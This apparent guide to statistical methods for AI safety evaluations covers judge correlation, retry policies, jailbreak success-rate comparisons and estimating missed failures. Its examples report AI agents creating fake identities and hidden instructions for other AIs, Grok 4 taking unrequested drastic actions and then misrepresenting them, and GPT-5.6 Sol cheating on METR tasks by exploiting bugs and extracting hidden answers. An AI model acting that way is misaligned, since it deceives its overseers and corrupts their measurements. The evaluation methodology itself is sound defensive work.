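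Sometimes the scenarios form groups. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to test whether fine-tuning on different versions of a dataset made GPT-4.1 behave worse. Each fine-tuned model went through 1,500 audits, with 100 scenarios for each of 15 kinds of bad conduct. Grouping the audits by kind of conduct made the confidence intervals 2.6 to 3.3 times as wide, so the 1,500 audits gave about as much information as 140 to 220 independent ones. With the wider intervals, none of the fine-tuned models differed clearly from the original. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because methods of this kind tend to understate uncertainty when there are few groups. This test had 15, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum.

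Whether to group by kind of conduct depends on the claim. If the team is interested only in those 15 kinds, it can treat them as fixed and let only the scenarios vary. To make a claim about misbehaviour in general, it has to group by kind, because the 15 are a small sample of many. Likewise, the 181 averages support a claim about how the model scores with Petri 2.0's two auditors and three judges, but they can't show how much the result would change with others.

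### Three judges can share one mistake

Averaging the judges' scores prevents triple counting, but their agreement still isn't three independent confirmations. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better response in each of 400 pairs with known answers. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The panel was equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, according to the design-effect formula applied to their errors.

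Larger panels don't solve this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine older models from seven families on 1,000 language-understanding questions and found that they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Asking the same judge repeatedly has a similar limit. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by one model were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings.

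Treating each vote as a separate observation can change a conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses, each with votes from ten smaller judges, and tested whether the judges preferred one side. The preference was significant in 79% of the draws when the test treated the votes as 1,000 observations, but in only 52% when it used one observation per pair. The gap was that large on only one of the four kinds of question, and on maths questions it was 2% at most. The effect therefore depends on the task, but using one observation per pair is the safe choice in every case.

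### When runs affect one another

Some of AISI's 122 runs were connected, because one agent left public messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for 10 affected runs in 122 is about 4.5% to 14.4%. It assumes independent runs, so the real uncertainty is probably larger, and no formula can correct for the dependence without a record of which runs influenced which. Evaluators can avoid the problem by removing everything an agent leaves behind before the next run starts.

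Even when runs are independent, the usual formula for a confidence interval, two standard errors either side of the average, can give impossible values for small counts. GPT-5.6 Sol had one affected run in 35, for which the formula gives a failure rate between −2.7% and 8.4%. The Wilson interval is 0.5% to 14.5%. *Position* (2025) advises against the usual formula for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

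### Many runs, one defect

A developer who wants to fix a model needs to know how many different things are wrong with it, and the number of failing runs doesn't show this. *Taxi* (2026), a system that groups agent transcripts by behaviour, put a set of nearly identical login failures from many unrelated runs into one cluster. All of them came from one revoked credential. Without the cluster, people might have investigated each run separately. (In a safety evaluation, these runs would belong in the ledger's errored column, because a revoked credential is not bad conduct by the model.)

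Merging can go too far, however. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) counts two incidents as the same failure if the same concrete measure would detect or prevent both, and as separate failures otherwise. It also excludes entries that only restate a listed failure in more general terms or describe one of its consequences.

In the AISI case, a faulty prompt led the agent in several runs to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed. Correcting the prompt would not have prevented all of the violations, so they don't all belong under "faulty prompt".

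The weak point of the test is the word "concrete". Cutting off the internet is a concrete measure that would have prevented all 19 actions, so the test would count fake identities and hidden instructions to other AI systems as one failure. That is reasonable for someone securing the test environment, but it merges too much for someone assessing the model, since a model that deceives people online might also deceive them in an ordinary chat. The team should therefore choose measures aimed at the conduct it is assessing and record which measure justifies each merger.

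Distinct failures can also occur in the same run. In the Petri 2.0 tests, Anthropic noticed that xAI's Grok 4 would take drastic steps nobody had asked for and then misrepresent them when questioned. Stopping the lie would not stop the action, so such a run belongs in both categories but counts once in the total of failing runs. Adding up flags across Petri's 38 dimensions would be a mistake because it could count the same run more than once.

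The ledger needs only one more column, to label the defect behind each failure. Each failure keeps its own row, so the failure rate doesn't change and anyone can later separate failures that were wrongly given the same label. When readers can't tell whether two failures share a defect, they should give them separate labels and note the possible match, because combining two labels takes seconds but splitting one means rereading the transcripts.

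The column can also change how a team judges an improvement. If the five extra detections in the running example all come from a defect that the old pipeline already exposed, the team has a better estimate of how often the model fails but nothing new to fix. One extra detection that reveals an unknown defect could be more useful to the developer than all five.

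## What retries do to the count

A retry gives a case a second result, so the team has to decide which one to record or how to combine the two.

If the team reruns the model instead of only judging the transcript again, a failure can become a clean run even if nobody made a mistake. A model revising its own answer, as in *Detection Without Correction*, isn't a retry in this sense, because the second answer builds on the first. The meaning of the result also depends on why the team retried.

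| Reason for the retry | What the result then describes |
|---|---|
| Someone doubts the verdict | The model's conduct, distorted in the direction in which the team looked again |
| The team planned repeats to find rare failures | Either the average failure rate or the chance of at least one failure, depending on how the team combines the repeats |
| The software crashed | Only the runs that can finish |
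| The model refused, or the answer was unusable | How the model behaves when someone keeps asking |

### Looking again at only half the verdicts

In an invented example separate from the running one, a team has 1,000 cases, of which 300 are true failures. Its judge gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time on both failures and clean cases, and its errors on a second look at a case are independent of its errors on the first.

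| Policy | True failures flagged (of 300) | Clean cases flagged (of 700) | Reported failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge every case once | 270 | 70 | 34% |
| Judge passed cases again and keep any flag | 297 | 133 | 43% |
| Judge flagged cases again and require both flags | 243 | 7 | 25% |
| Judge every case three times and take the majority | 292 | 20 | 31% |

The judge first passes 30 failures and 630 clean cases. If it rechecks those, it flags 27 of the failures but also 63 of the clean cases, and the reported rate rises by nine points. If it instead rechecks the cases it flagged, the rate falls by nine points, even though the tested model and the transcripts are the same.

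Two groups can honestly say they double-checked their results, yet one will report 43% and the other 25%. This is because people who want to find failures tend to recheck the passes, while people who want to release a model tend to recheck the flags.

The first row of retries also describes a follow-up stage that only runs the same judge again. Its developers could truthfully report that it caught 90% of the failures that the first look missed. More retries would look even better to them. If the team keeps rejudging whatever still passes, up to five looks per case, it will flag practically every true failure but also 41% of the clean cases, so it will report a failure rate of 59%.

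Rechecking only the flagged cases reduces wrong verdicts from 100 to 64 and raises the share of flagged cases that are real failures from 79% to 97%. That makes the list more useful to someone who will read the cases. But the estimated failure rate becomes 25%, which is slightly further from the true 30% than the 34% from a single look.

These figures assume independent errors, which is one extreme. At the other extreme, a judge that always repeats its first verdict would give 34% under every policy. Real judges are somewhere in between, but many may be close to the second extreme, since ten ratings from one model can be worth fewer than two independent ones, as the previous section showed. For those judges, one-sided retrying distorts the count less than the table shows, but taking a majority also helps less.

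Rerunning the model can distort the result even if the judge is perfect. Suppose a model fails 30% of the time in every scenario, and the team reruns each failed scenario and keeps only the second result. The measured failure rate drops to 9%. Teams may do this innocently, for example because they suspect a glitch in the simulated tools caused the failure. But glitches can also cause passes, which these teams don't rerun.

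### At least one failure in ten attempts

Some failures are so rare that a single run per scenario will probably miss them, so teams plan repeats. If the model fails with probability *p* on each attempt, it gets through one attempt without failing with probability 1 − *p*, and through *k* independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. So

chance of at least one failure in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

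The same formula applies to a judge's false alarms on a model that never fails.

| Chance per attempt | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |

A model that fails in 2% of attempts will fail at least once in 18% of scenarios if each scenario runs ten times. Over the same ten runs, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag 10% of scenarios in which the model did nothing wrong. A team that moves from one run to ten but still reports "scenarios with a failure" could report a ninefold increase even though neither the model nor the judge changed.

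The evaluation software makes it easy to overlook the choice of how to combine repeated runs. Inspect, the open-source framework that Petri runs on, calls planned repeats "epochs", and its *Scoring Metrics* lists several ways to combine them. Suppose a model fails in exactly one of five runs in every scenario, and a failure scores 1. The reported failure rate is 20% if the team takes the mean, 0% if it takes the majority and 100% if it takes the maximum.

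The average failure rate also isn't enough to work out the failure rate over many attempts. If the average is 2%, the model might fail 2% of the time in every scenario, and ten runs of each would expose a failure in 18% of scenarios. Or it might always fail in 2% of scenarios and never in the others, and ten runs would find no more failing scenarios than one run. Only repeated runs of the same scenario can distinguish these two cases.

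*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents carry out banking tasks, shows how far apart the measures can be. Each model attempted each of 25 tasks eight times. These results are from one of the benchmark's settings:

| Model | Tasks completed at least once | Tasks completed all eight times |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini | 19 (76%) | 0 (0%) |
| Opus | 17 (68%) | 6 (24%) |
| Grok | 20 (80%) | 1 (4%) |
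| Sol | 20 (80%) | 8 (32%) |

Gemini beats Opus on the first measure but loses badly on the second. Grok and Sol tie on the first, but Sol's higher score on the second would make it much more useful to a bank. The two measures switch roles in a safety test, where a model fails if it completes a harmful task even once and is reliably safe only if it behaves well every time. *Bank-World* also notes that the all-success rate predicts the results of eight new attempts only if the attempts are independent and the setup stays fixed.

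False alarms build up over repeated attempts just as real failures do, and they can outnumber them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gave a model each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with no trick in the wording. A check that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success found at least one for every request, a success rate of 100%. The author read the answers and informally estimated the rate at about 42%. Even a fairly accurate check can produce a gap this large. If it mistakes only 5% of harmless answers for harmful ones, then after 100 attempts per request it will wrongly flag more than 99% of the requests that never received a harmful answer.

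Still, the at-least-once rate is sometimes the right measure. An attacker who gets a refusal can resend the same request with little effort, and needs only one answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* argues for this reason that safety guarantees should cover repeated interaction. Similarly, an agent with access to a company's records needs only one bad run to delete them. In such cases *k* should be roughly the number of attempts the model will face in use, and someone should read the flagged runs, since one confirmed failure proves that the model can fail. The per-attempt rate is better for estimating how much harm a model does in ordinary use, where most people ask once. It is also better for checking whether a new version is safer, because the at-least-once rate comes close to 100% for both versions when *k* is large.

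### Comparing attack success rates

Many of the attack success rates reported in jailbreak research count at least one success in many attempts as a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together make it meaningful to compare two such rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). Comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one would violate the first condition, however many patients took part.

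Chouldechova and colleagues found much the same mistake in a widely cited 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. The paper reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B for its own method, which varies the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, and 0.31 for a method that adds an optimised string of text to the request. But the first method sampled 392 responses to each request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge, while the second method sampled only one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, 392 responses have a 98% chance of including at least one success, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. The second method had produced 500 strings for each request on the way to its final one, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that trying 392 of those would have made a fairer test.

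They then reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed at around 0.2, except at the highest temperatures, which make word choice most random. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses still rose with temperature, because more randomness made many requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had practically none.

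Suppose one request succeeds 40% of the time and another never does, for an average of 20%. Over 49 attempts at each, the first will almost certainly succeed at least once and the second never will, so the expected at-least-once rate is about 50%. If the chances become 38% and 2%, the average is still 20%. The first request is still almost certain to succeed within 49 attempts, but the second now has a 63% chance, which raises the expected at-least-once rate to 81%. A developer who saw only that rate would conclude that the model had become much less safe, while one who saw only the average would conclude that nothing had changed.

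Repeated attempts alone may explain much of the apparent advantage of jailbreak methods. Chu and colleagues compared 17 methods, allowing each about 50 attempts per request, with plain requests that got one attempt. On Llama 2 7B, the plain requests scored 0.31 and the best method scored 0.88. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, they scored 0.83. The two studies didn't use identical judges, so the comparison is rough. Many of the 160 supposedly harmful requests were harmless (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), so some of the 0.83 comes from the model answering questions it was allowed to answer. Those requests also raised the jailbreak methods' scores, yet most of the methods scored below 0.6.

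The harmless requests are one failure of measurement validity, and judges whose error rates differ between models are another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each produce harmful answers half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly, yet the expected success rates based on its verdicts are 46% and 60%. This happens if, say, the judge detects 76% of the first model's harmful answers with a false-alarm rate of 16%, and 90% of the second's with a false-alarm rate of 30%. Because overall accuracy would hide this difference, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each tested model and each attack method.

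Attempts can also differ between models within one evaluation. Song and Qi (2026), in *ANCHOR*, report that every model they tested ended up complying with every harmful task. An automated user needed an average of 3.9 to 4.7 turns per task with five open models, and never more than nine. Claude Haiku 4.5 held out for an average of 19.7 turns, and up to 38. A refusal rate of zero for every model is correct but leaves out a difference of more than a factor of four. The formula for *k* attempts doesn't apply here, because each turn builds on the earlier ones. The number of turns is a result in its own right, and it belongs next to the compliance rate. (Giving two pipelines the same number of attempts is a matter for "Comparing the old pipeline with the new one".)

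### When a run crashes

Retrying a run that crashed before anyone saw a verdict is harmless if the crash had nothing to do with what the model was doing.

Inspect's *Handling Errors* warns that this may not hold. If a bug in an agent affects only certain kinds of input, those inputs get more attempts than the rest and may have a higher chance of success. Users who turn on automatic retries should check afterwards that the retried cases don't have significantly different results from the others. The check is worth doing, but the retried cases may differ because they were harder to begin with, and if there are only 20 of them, even a large distortion may not be statistically significant.

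Inspect can also score a run that ended in an error, using whatever the agent had done up to that point. But if retries are on, it scores only the final attempt, though it keeps a record of the earlier errors. That is sensible when testing whether an agent can solve a puzzle. But in a safety test, if an agent deleted the files it was told to protect, crashed because they were gone, and behaved well on the second attempt, the results would show one clean run.

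According to Inspect's *Scoring Policy*, an error in the judge's software can also cause the whole case to run again, including the tested model's part. If the judge times out on long transcripts, the model gets another attempt at those cases, and its first attempt is never judged. A team can avoid this by saving the transcript and rerunning only the judge.

The best-documented distortion from crash retries is a bias toward short responses. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical paper for a family of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes the problem in the system that generates text for training. Other jobs and hardware faults can interrupt that system at any time. Restarting an interrupted response from scratch is "mathematically incorrect", according to the paper, because short responses are more likely to finish before an interruption, so the finished set contains too many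 of them. DeepSeek's system saves every token as the model produces it and continues from there. Regenerating the response with the same random seed would also work if the software were fully deterministic, but the model would have to generate the same text twice.

Grabowski, in *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper*, tested the claim on 100,000 short literary works by one of DeepSeek's models, which could choose forms ranging from a one-line poem to a novel chapter. He simulated random interruptions frequent enough to stop 10% of requests, and retried each interrupted request until it succeeded. Haikus took about two seconds to write and failed 7% of the time, while novel chapters took nearly 12 seconds and failed 31% of the time. After the retries, the average work was 19% shorter and there were 22% fewer novel chapters.

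The size of the effect is easy to predict:

final share = original share × chance of finishing ÷ average chance of finishing

For the novel chapters this gives 11.5% × 0.69 ÷ 0.90, or 8.8%, and the simulation gave 8.9%.

Grabowski points out that a long benchmark response may be one in which the model is stuck, so a retry could raise its score. Safety evaluations have a similar problem if bad conduct takes longer than good conduct, as it may when an agent has to look for a way around a restriction. If true failures in the running example crashed as often as novel chapters, and clean runs as often as haikus, about 76 of every 1,000 finished runs would be true failures instead of 100. A pipeline that crashed more often would make the model look safer, so a new pipeline that crashed less often would find more failures for that reason alone.

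### When the model refuses or the answer is unusable

When a test checks whether a model will help with a violent plan, a refusal is a result, and the correct one. A team that keeps asking until the model complies is instead measuring how well the model's refusal holds up under pressure, which may be worth measuring separately.

A test of dangerous abilities can instead understate what a model can do. Inspect's *Fallbacks* explains that a refusal normally counts as an ordinary output and typically scores zero, as a failed attempt would. The score then doesn't distinguish a model that refuses to hack from one that can't. Users can make Inspect treat refusals as errors so that they stand out. But if automatic retries after errors are also on, every refusal leads to another attempt, and the team is again asking until the model agrees.

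In Inspect, one type of agent retries a refusal three times by default, while another doesn't retry at all. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time and the attempts are independent, it will refuse all four times in 41% of cases. Two teams could test the same model on the same scenarios and report refusal rates of 80% and 41% because they chose different agents.

Inspect can also pass a declined request to a different model. Anthropic's Claude 5 models have safety filters that can decline a request, and Inspect can then have an older model answer, such as Claude Opus 4.8 in place of Claude Fable 5. This helps finish a run, but the transcript then contains responses from two models. Inspect records which model wrote each response, so the ledger can too, and failures in Opus 4.8's responses shouldn't count against Fable 5.

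Inspect handles unusable answers from the tested model and from the judge differently. If the tested model doesn't follow the required format, its answer counts as wrong. If the judge's verdict is unreadable, Inspect excludes the case from the score and doesn't rerun the judge. *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four cases: one right answer, one wrong answer, one error during scoring and one unreadable verdict. The reported accuracy is 50%, because only the right and wrong answers count.

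Planned repeats can hide missing verdicts. If one of two runs gets a correct score and the other gets no verdict, Inspect's default averaging gives the case a full score and reports no unscored cases. The individual results remain in the log, but someone has to look for them.

### Leaving a run out

Excluding a run can have much the same effect as retrying it. In Grabowski's experiment every request had the same wording, so if he had thrown away the interrupted requests instead of retrying them, he would have ended up with the same mix of poems and chapters, only fewer of them. When the scenarios differ, excluding a run is worse than retrying it, because exclusion can remove the hardest scenarios altogether.

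That happened to METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

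| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The three results come from the same runs but differ by a factor of at least 24. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as failures, METR's standard method, assumes that the model couldn't have done the work honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and it judged from other evidence that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models.

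A safety evaluation may not face the same dilemma, since cheating is itself bad conduct and can be recorded that way in the results. But it will have other runs without a usable verdict, and the team can at least report how much those runs could change the result. If 1,000 runs include 100 confirmed failures and 40 runs that nobody could judge, the failure rate is between 10% and 14%. If the team leaves out the 40 and reports only 10.4%, readers can't tell that the rate could be as high as 14%.

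### A retry policy

The team should write its retry policy before it sees any results, stating what triggers a retry, how many attempts are allowed and how the attempts combine into one result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety evaluations, recommends choosing a series of attempt limits in advance and reporting the result at each, since a team that chooses afterwards can pick the limit that suits it.

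The policy also has to state whether attempts continue after an early one makes the model fail, because stopping there can distort the average failure rate. Suppose the model always fails in half the scenarios and never fails in the other half, and the team stops each scenario at the first failure or after ten attempts. The team will record one failure for every 11 attempts, or 9%, although the true average is 50%. Running every scenario ten times avoids this.

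The team should apply the same retry policy whatever the verdict. If it rechecks flagged cases, it should also recheck passed cases, or a random sample of them if there are too many. It can still use a confirmation stage that checks only flagged cases, but then it has to measure how that stage affects misses, and it can't treat the length of the final list as an estimate of how often the model fails. After a crash, the team should resume the run where it stopped if the software can do that.

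The ledger should keep every attempt, with its number and the reason for the retry. This includes crashed runs, and someone should check their partial transcripts for bad conduct. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because existing logs weren't detailed enough to recalculate the published rates. If a team overwrites its first attempts, its readers can't recalculate its rates from the logs either.

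Finally, the team should publish the first-attempt result next to the final one and state how many attempts produced each. In the invented example, it would report that the judge flagged 34% of cases on the first attempt and 43% in total after rechecking the rest. Readers could then see that the second attempt added nine of the 43 points, and ask how many of those 90 extra flags anyone has confirmed.

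## Estimating what the pipeline missed

Suppose the team in the running example reads all 78 runs on the new pipeline's final list and confirms that 65 are true failures. The team can then calculate the pipeline's precision, which is 83%, but not its detection rate, because reading the flagged runs doesn't reveal how many failures are among the other 922. If there are none, the pipeline caught every failure, and if there are 585, it caught a tenth of them.

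In a real ledger, most of the reference column is unknown, so the team has to decide which runs to check. Reading the 65 runs that the confirmation stage dropped would reveal 15 more failures. The pipeline therefore caught 65 of at least 80 failures, a detection rate of at most 81%. The remaining misses are among the 857 runs that neither judge flagged, and the team has no particular reason to read any of those.

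### Checking only the disagreements

A team that is short of reviewers may run two judges and send people only the cases on which the judges disagree. Medical laboratories have long done the same with diagnostic tests, under the name discrepant resolution, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against it. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) explains why with an invented example, in which 220 people take a new test and an older, imperfect one:

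| New test | Old test | People | Have the condition | Don't have it |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |
| Total | | 220 | 51 | 169 |

The tests agree on 211 of the 220 people, or 95.9%. The laboratory then checks the nine disagreements against a reference standard (the medical term for a reference check), so it sees the last two columns only for the two middle rows. The new test is right about eight of the nine. If the laboratory corrects the old test's result for those eight, agreement rises to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. The corrected table also seems to show that the new test detects 45 of 46 cases, or 98%.

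Its true detection rate is 44 of 51, or 86.3%. Both tests were wrong about the same seven people, and nobody rechecked those results because the tests agreed. Six of the seven had the condition and are missing from the count of cases. The seventh did not have it but is counted as a detection.

Agreement couldn't have fallen, because the recheck covered only the results that disagreed. The FDA points out that even settling them by coin flip would raise the figure. With nine disagreements, coin flips would favor the new test four or five times on average, raising agreement to about 98% without providing any information about which test was right. The chance that all nine flips would go against the new test, leaving the figure unchanged, is 1 in 512.

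Rechecking the results on which two tests disagree can show which test is right more often, if the reference standard is sound, but not by how much. To estimate a detection rate, the laboratory also has to check at least some of the results on which the tests agree.

The practice has had defenders. In the 1990s, new genetic tests for chlamydia could find infections that cell culture, the usual reference, had missed, so treating culture as the truth made the new tests look worse than they were. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* concluded that rechecking the specimens that only the new test called positive left a small bias in specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate), generally smaller than the bias from relying on culture alone. But the paper also found that the estimated detection rate depended critically on whether culture ever produced false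 positives.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 are infected. The new test detects 90% of the infections and has no false positives, while culture independently detects 70%. Both tests miss three infections, which are left out of the count, so the new test's estimated detection rate is 90 of 97, or 93%. If culture also wrongly identifies 1% of the 900 healthy people as infected and nobody rechecks those nine, they count as infections the new test missed. The estimate then falls to 90 of 106, or 85%.

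*Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998), however, found that the bias usually makes the test look better than it is, and that the share of abnormal specimens matters most for detection rate and precision when that share is low. This objection is serious for safety evaluations, where true failures are often rare and people most need the detection rate, because the defence mainly covers the false-alarm rate.

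Medical researchers still differ in what they do with rechecked results, although the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that experts typically don't recommend the method. The *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 discrepant results and reported that positive agreement "improved to 95.3%", though 34 of the discrepancies remained unresolved. The *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* handled this better. It investigated the disagreements and published the findings, but left the performance figures unchanged.

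### An audit of the problems that models failed

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model solves a problem if its code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team re-verified any issue they flagged. OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required particular details, such as a function name that the problem never mentioned. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The other seven had miscellaneous flaws.

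OpenAI picked the 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently over 64 runs. That selection suits OpenAI's question of whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's, because tests that reject correct solutions will be concentrated among the problems that models often fail. But the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362.

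The audit also can't show how often the tests accept wrong solutions. If a problem's tests accepted almost anything, o3 would pass them every time, so OpenAI's selection rule would have excluded the problem. The audit therefore covered the problems where tests most often reject correct solutions, but left out those where tests would most often accept wrong ones.

Problems that models solve can also have unfair tests. If a test unfairly requires a particular function name, a model that has memorized the name will pass, and the problem will look sound. OpenAI found signs that models had seen some of the published solutions in training, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible.

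OpenAI still had good reason to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The best model scored 80.9%, so it failed about 19% of problems, and at least 16% of all problems were flawed. But to estimate how many passing solutions were wrong, engineers would have to read the code in a random sample of them.

### Sampling every exit

The same remedy works for a staged pipeline. The team draws a random sample from every exit, including the ones where nothing seems to have gone wrong, and gives each sampled run the same reference check. It can check a different share of each exit as long as it knows the shares and weights the results accordingly. In the running example, the team has time to check all 78 kept flags, all 65 dropped flags and 200 of the 857 runs that neither judge flagged:

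| Exit | Runs | Checked | Failures found | Runs each checked run represents | Estimated failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag kept | 78 | 78 | 65 | 1 | 65 |
| Flag dropped | 65 | 65 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Never flagged | 857 | 200 | 5 | 4.3 | 21 |
| Total | 1,000 | 343 | 85 | | 101 |

The five failures in the last sample imply about 21 misses among the 857 runs. The estimated detection rate is therefore 65 of 101, or 64%, close to the true 65%.

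If the team forgot the weights, it would divide 65 by the 85 failures it had found and report 76%. That calculation treats all 657 unread runs as clean. Medical statisticians call this verification bias.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only five failures. The 95% Wilson interval for 5 failures in 200 runs is 1.1% to 5.7%, which means between 9 and 49 misses among the 857 runs and a detection rate between 50% and 73%. These ranges account only for random variation in which never-flagged runs were sampled, not for reviewer mistakes or the chance that another 1,000 runs of the same model would turn out differently. If the team doubled the sample to 400 and found nine failures, the range for the detection rate would narrow only to about 56% to 72%. Even finding no failures in 200 runs would be consistent with up to about 16 misses.

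Still, the estimate depends mostly on random selection. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, distinguish between what the checked cases prove by themselves and what random sampling allows a team to infer. The 657 unread runs could all be clean or all be failures, so the checks alone prove only that the detection rate is between 9% and 76%. If the team had chosen the 200 runs because they looked interesting, it could not narrow that range.

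Reviewers should not know which exit a run came from. If they know that two judges have passed a run, they may skim it, particularly after reading 30 clean ones in a row. The team can prevent this by removing the verdicts and shuffling all 343 runs together.

Reviewers' false alarms also matter more than usual, because each run in the never-flagged sample represents four. If a reviewer wrongly marks 1% of clean runs as failures, the sample will contain about two false failures, and the team will report about eight misses that don't exist. It is worth having two people read each sampled run independently. Having a second person read only the failures would take less work, but it would bring back the one-sided rechecking described in "What retries do to the count".

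The team should also fix the sample size in advance, because an ordinary 95% interval isn't designed for reading cases until the result looks convincing. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 cases, recalculating the interval after every case. The ordinary interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A wider type of interval, built for repeated checks, did so in 99.5%.

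A large exit can be divided further, for example by the judge's score, so that the team can read more of the runs that only just passed. Choi and colleagues tested this idea using models' confidence in their own answers. They simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, with 200 human labels per audit. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when every confidence group received the same number of checks, and 2.5 points when larger groups received proportionally more, which was almost as good as the best possible allocation. The confidence scores didn't have to be accurate, because the estimate came from random checks within each group. But every group needs some checks, because a team that never reads the lowest-scoring runs can't learn what is in them.

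Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, used this kind of sampling in a literature review. Claude Opus 4.8 screened 2,245 research records, keeping 178 and excluding 2,067. Two people then read all 178 and a random 207 of the exclusions, without seeing the model's decisions or each other's. They found one wrongly excluded record among the 207, a rate of 0.48% (95% interval 0.01% to 2.66%). At that rate, the model missed about nine more among the 1,860 exclusions that nobody checked, with a range of zero to 50.

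The review also reports that the model kept 114 of the 115 relevant records (99.1%) in the set that people checked. This figure is correct for that set, but the set includes every record the model kept and only a tenth of those it excluded. Adding the nine estimated misses lowers the figure to about 92%, and adding 50 would lower it to 69%. Mughal and Bilal list possible missed records as a limitation.

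A perfect score in a small sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham et al., 2026) tested whether AI judges can find errors in medical notes. A physician on the research team reviewed ten notes on which two of the methods disagreed, and sided with the same method every time. If the methods were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur only 0.2% of the time. But the true rate at which the physician would side with that method could plausibly be as low as 72%, the lower end of the Wilson interval. And because the physician saw only disagreements, this result can't show how often both methods missed an error.

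### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

Checking hundreds of runs for every new model is expensive, so a team may want to measure its pipeline's error rates once and reuse them. If it knows the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, it can work backwards from the share of runs flagged:

true failure rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This is the equation for flags from the first section, solved for the number of true failures. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges. In the running example, both pipelines flag 7.8% of runs but have different error rates:

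| | Flagged | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old pipeline | 7.8% | 60% | 2.0% | (7.8 − 2.0) ÷ (60 − 2.0) = 10% |
| New pipeline | 7.8% | 65% | 1.4% | (7.8 − 1.4) ÷ (65 − 1.4) = 10% |

Without the correction, the direction of the error depends on how often the model fails. Misses and false alarms cancel out when the true failure rate equals the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. For the new pipeline, this is 1.4 ÷ (1.4 + 35), or about 4%. The pipeline overstates the failure rate of models that fail less often than this and understates it for models that fail more often, so the gap between a safe model and a dangerous one looks smaller than it is.

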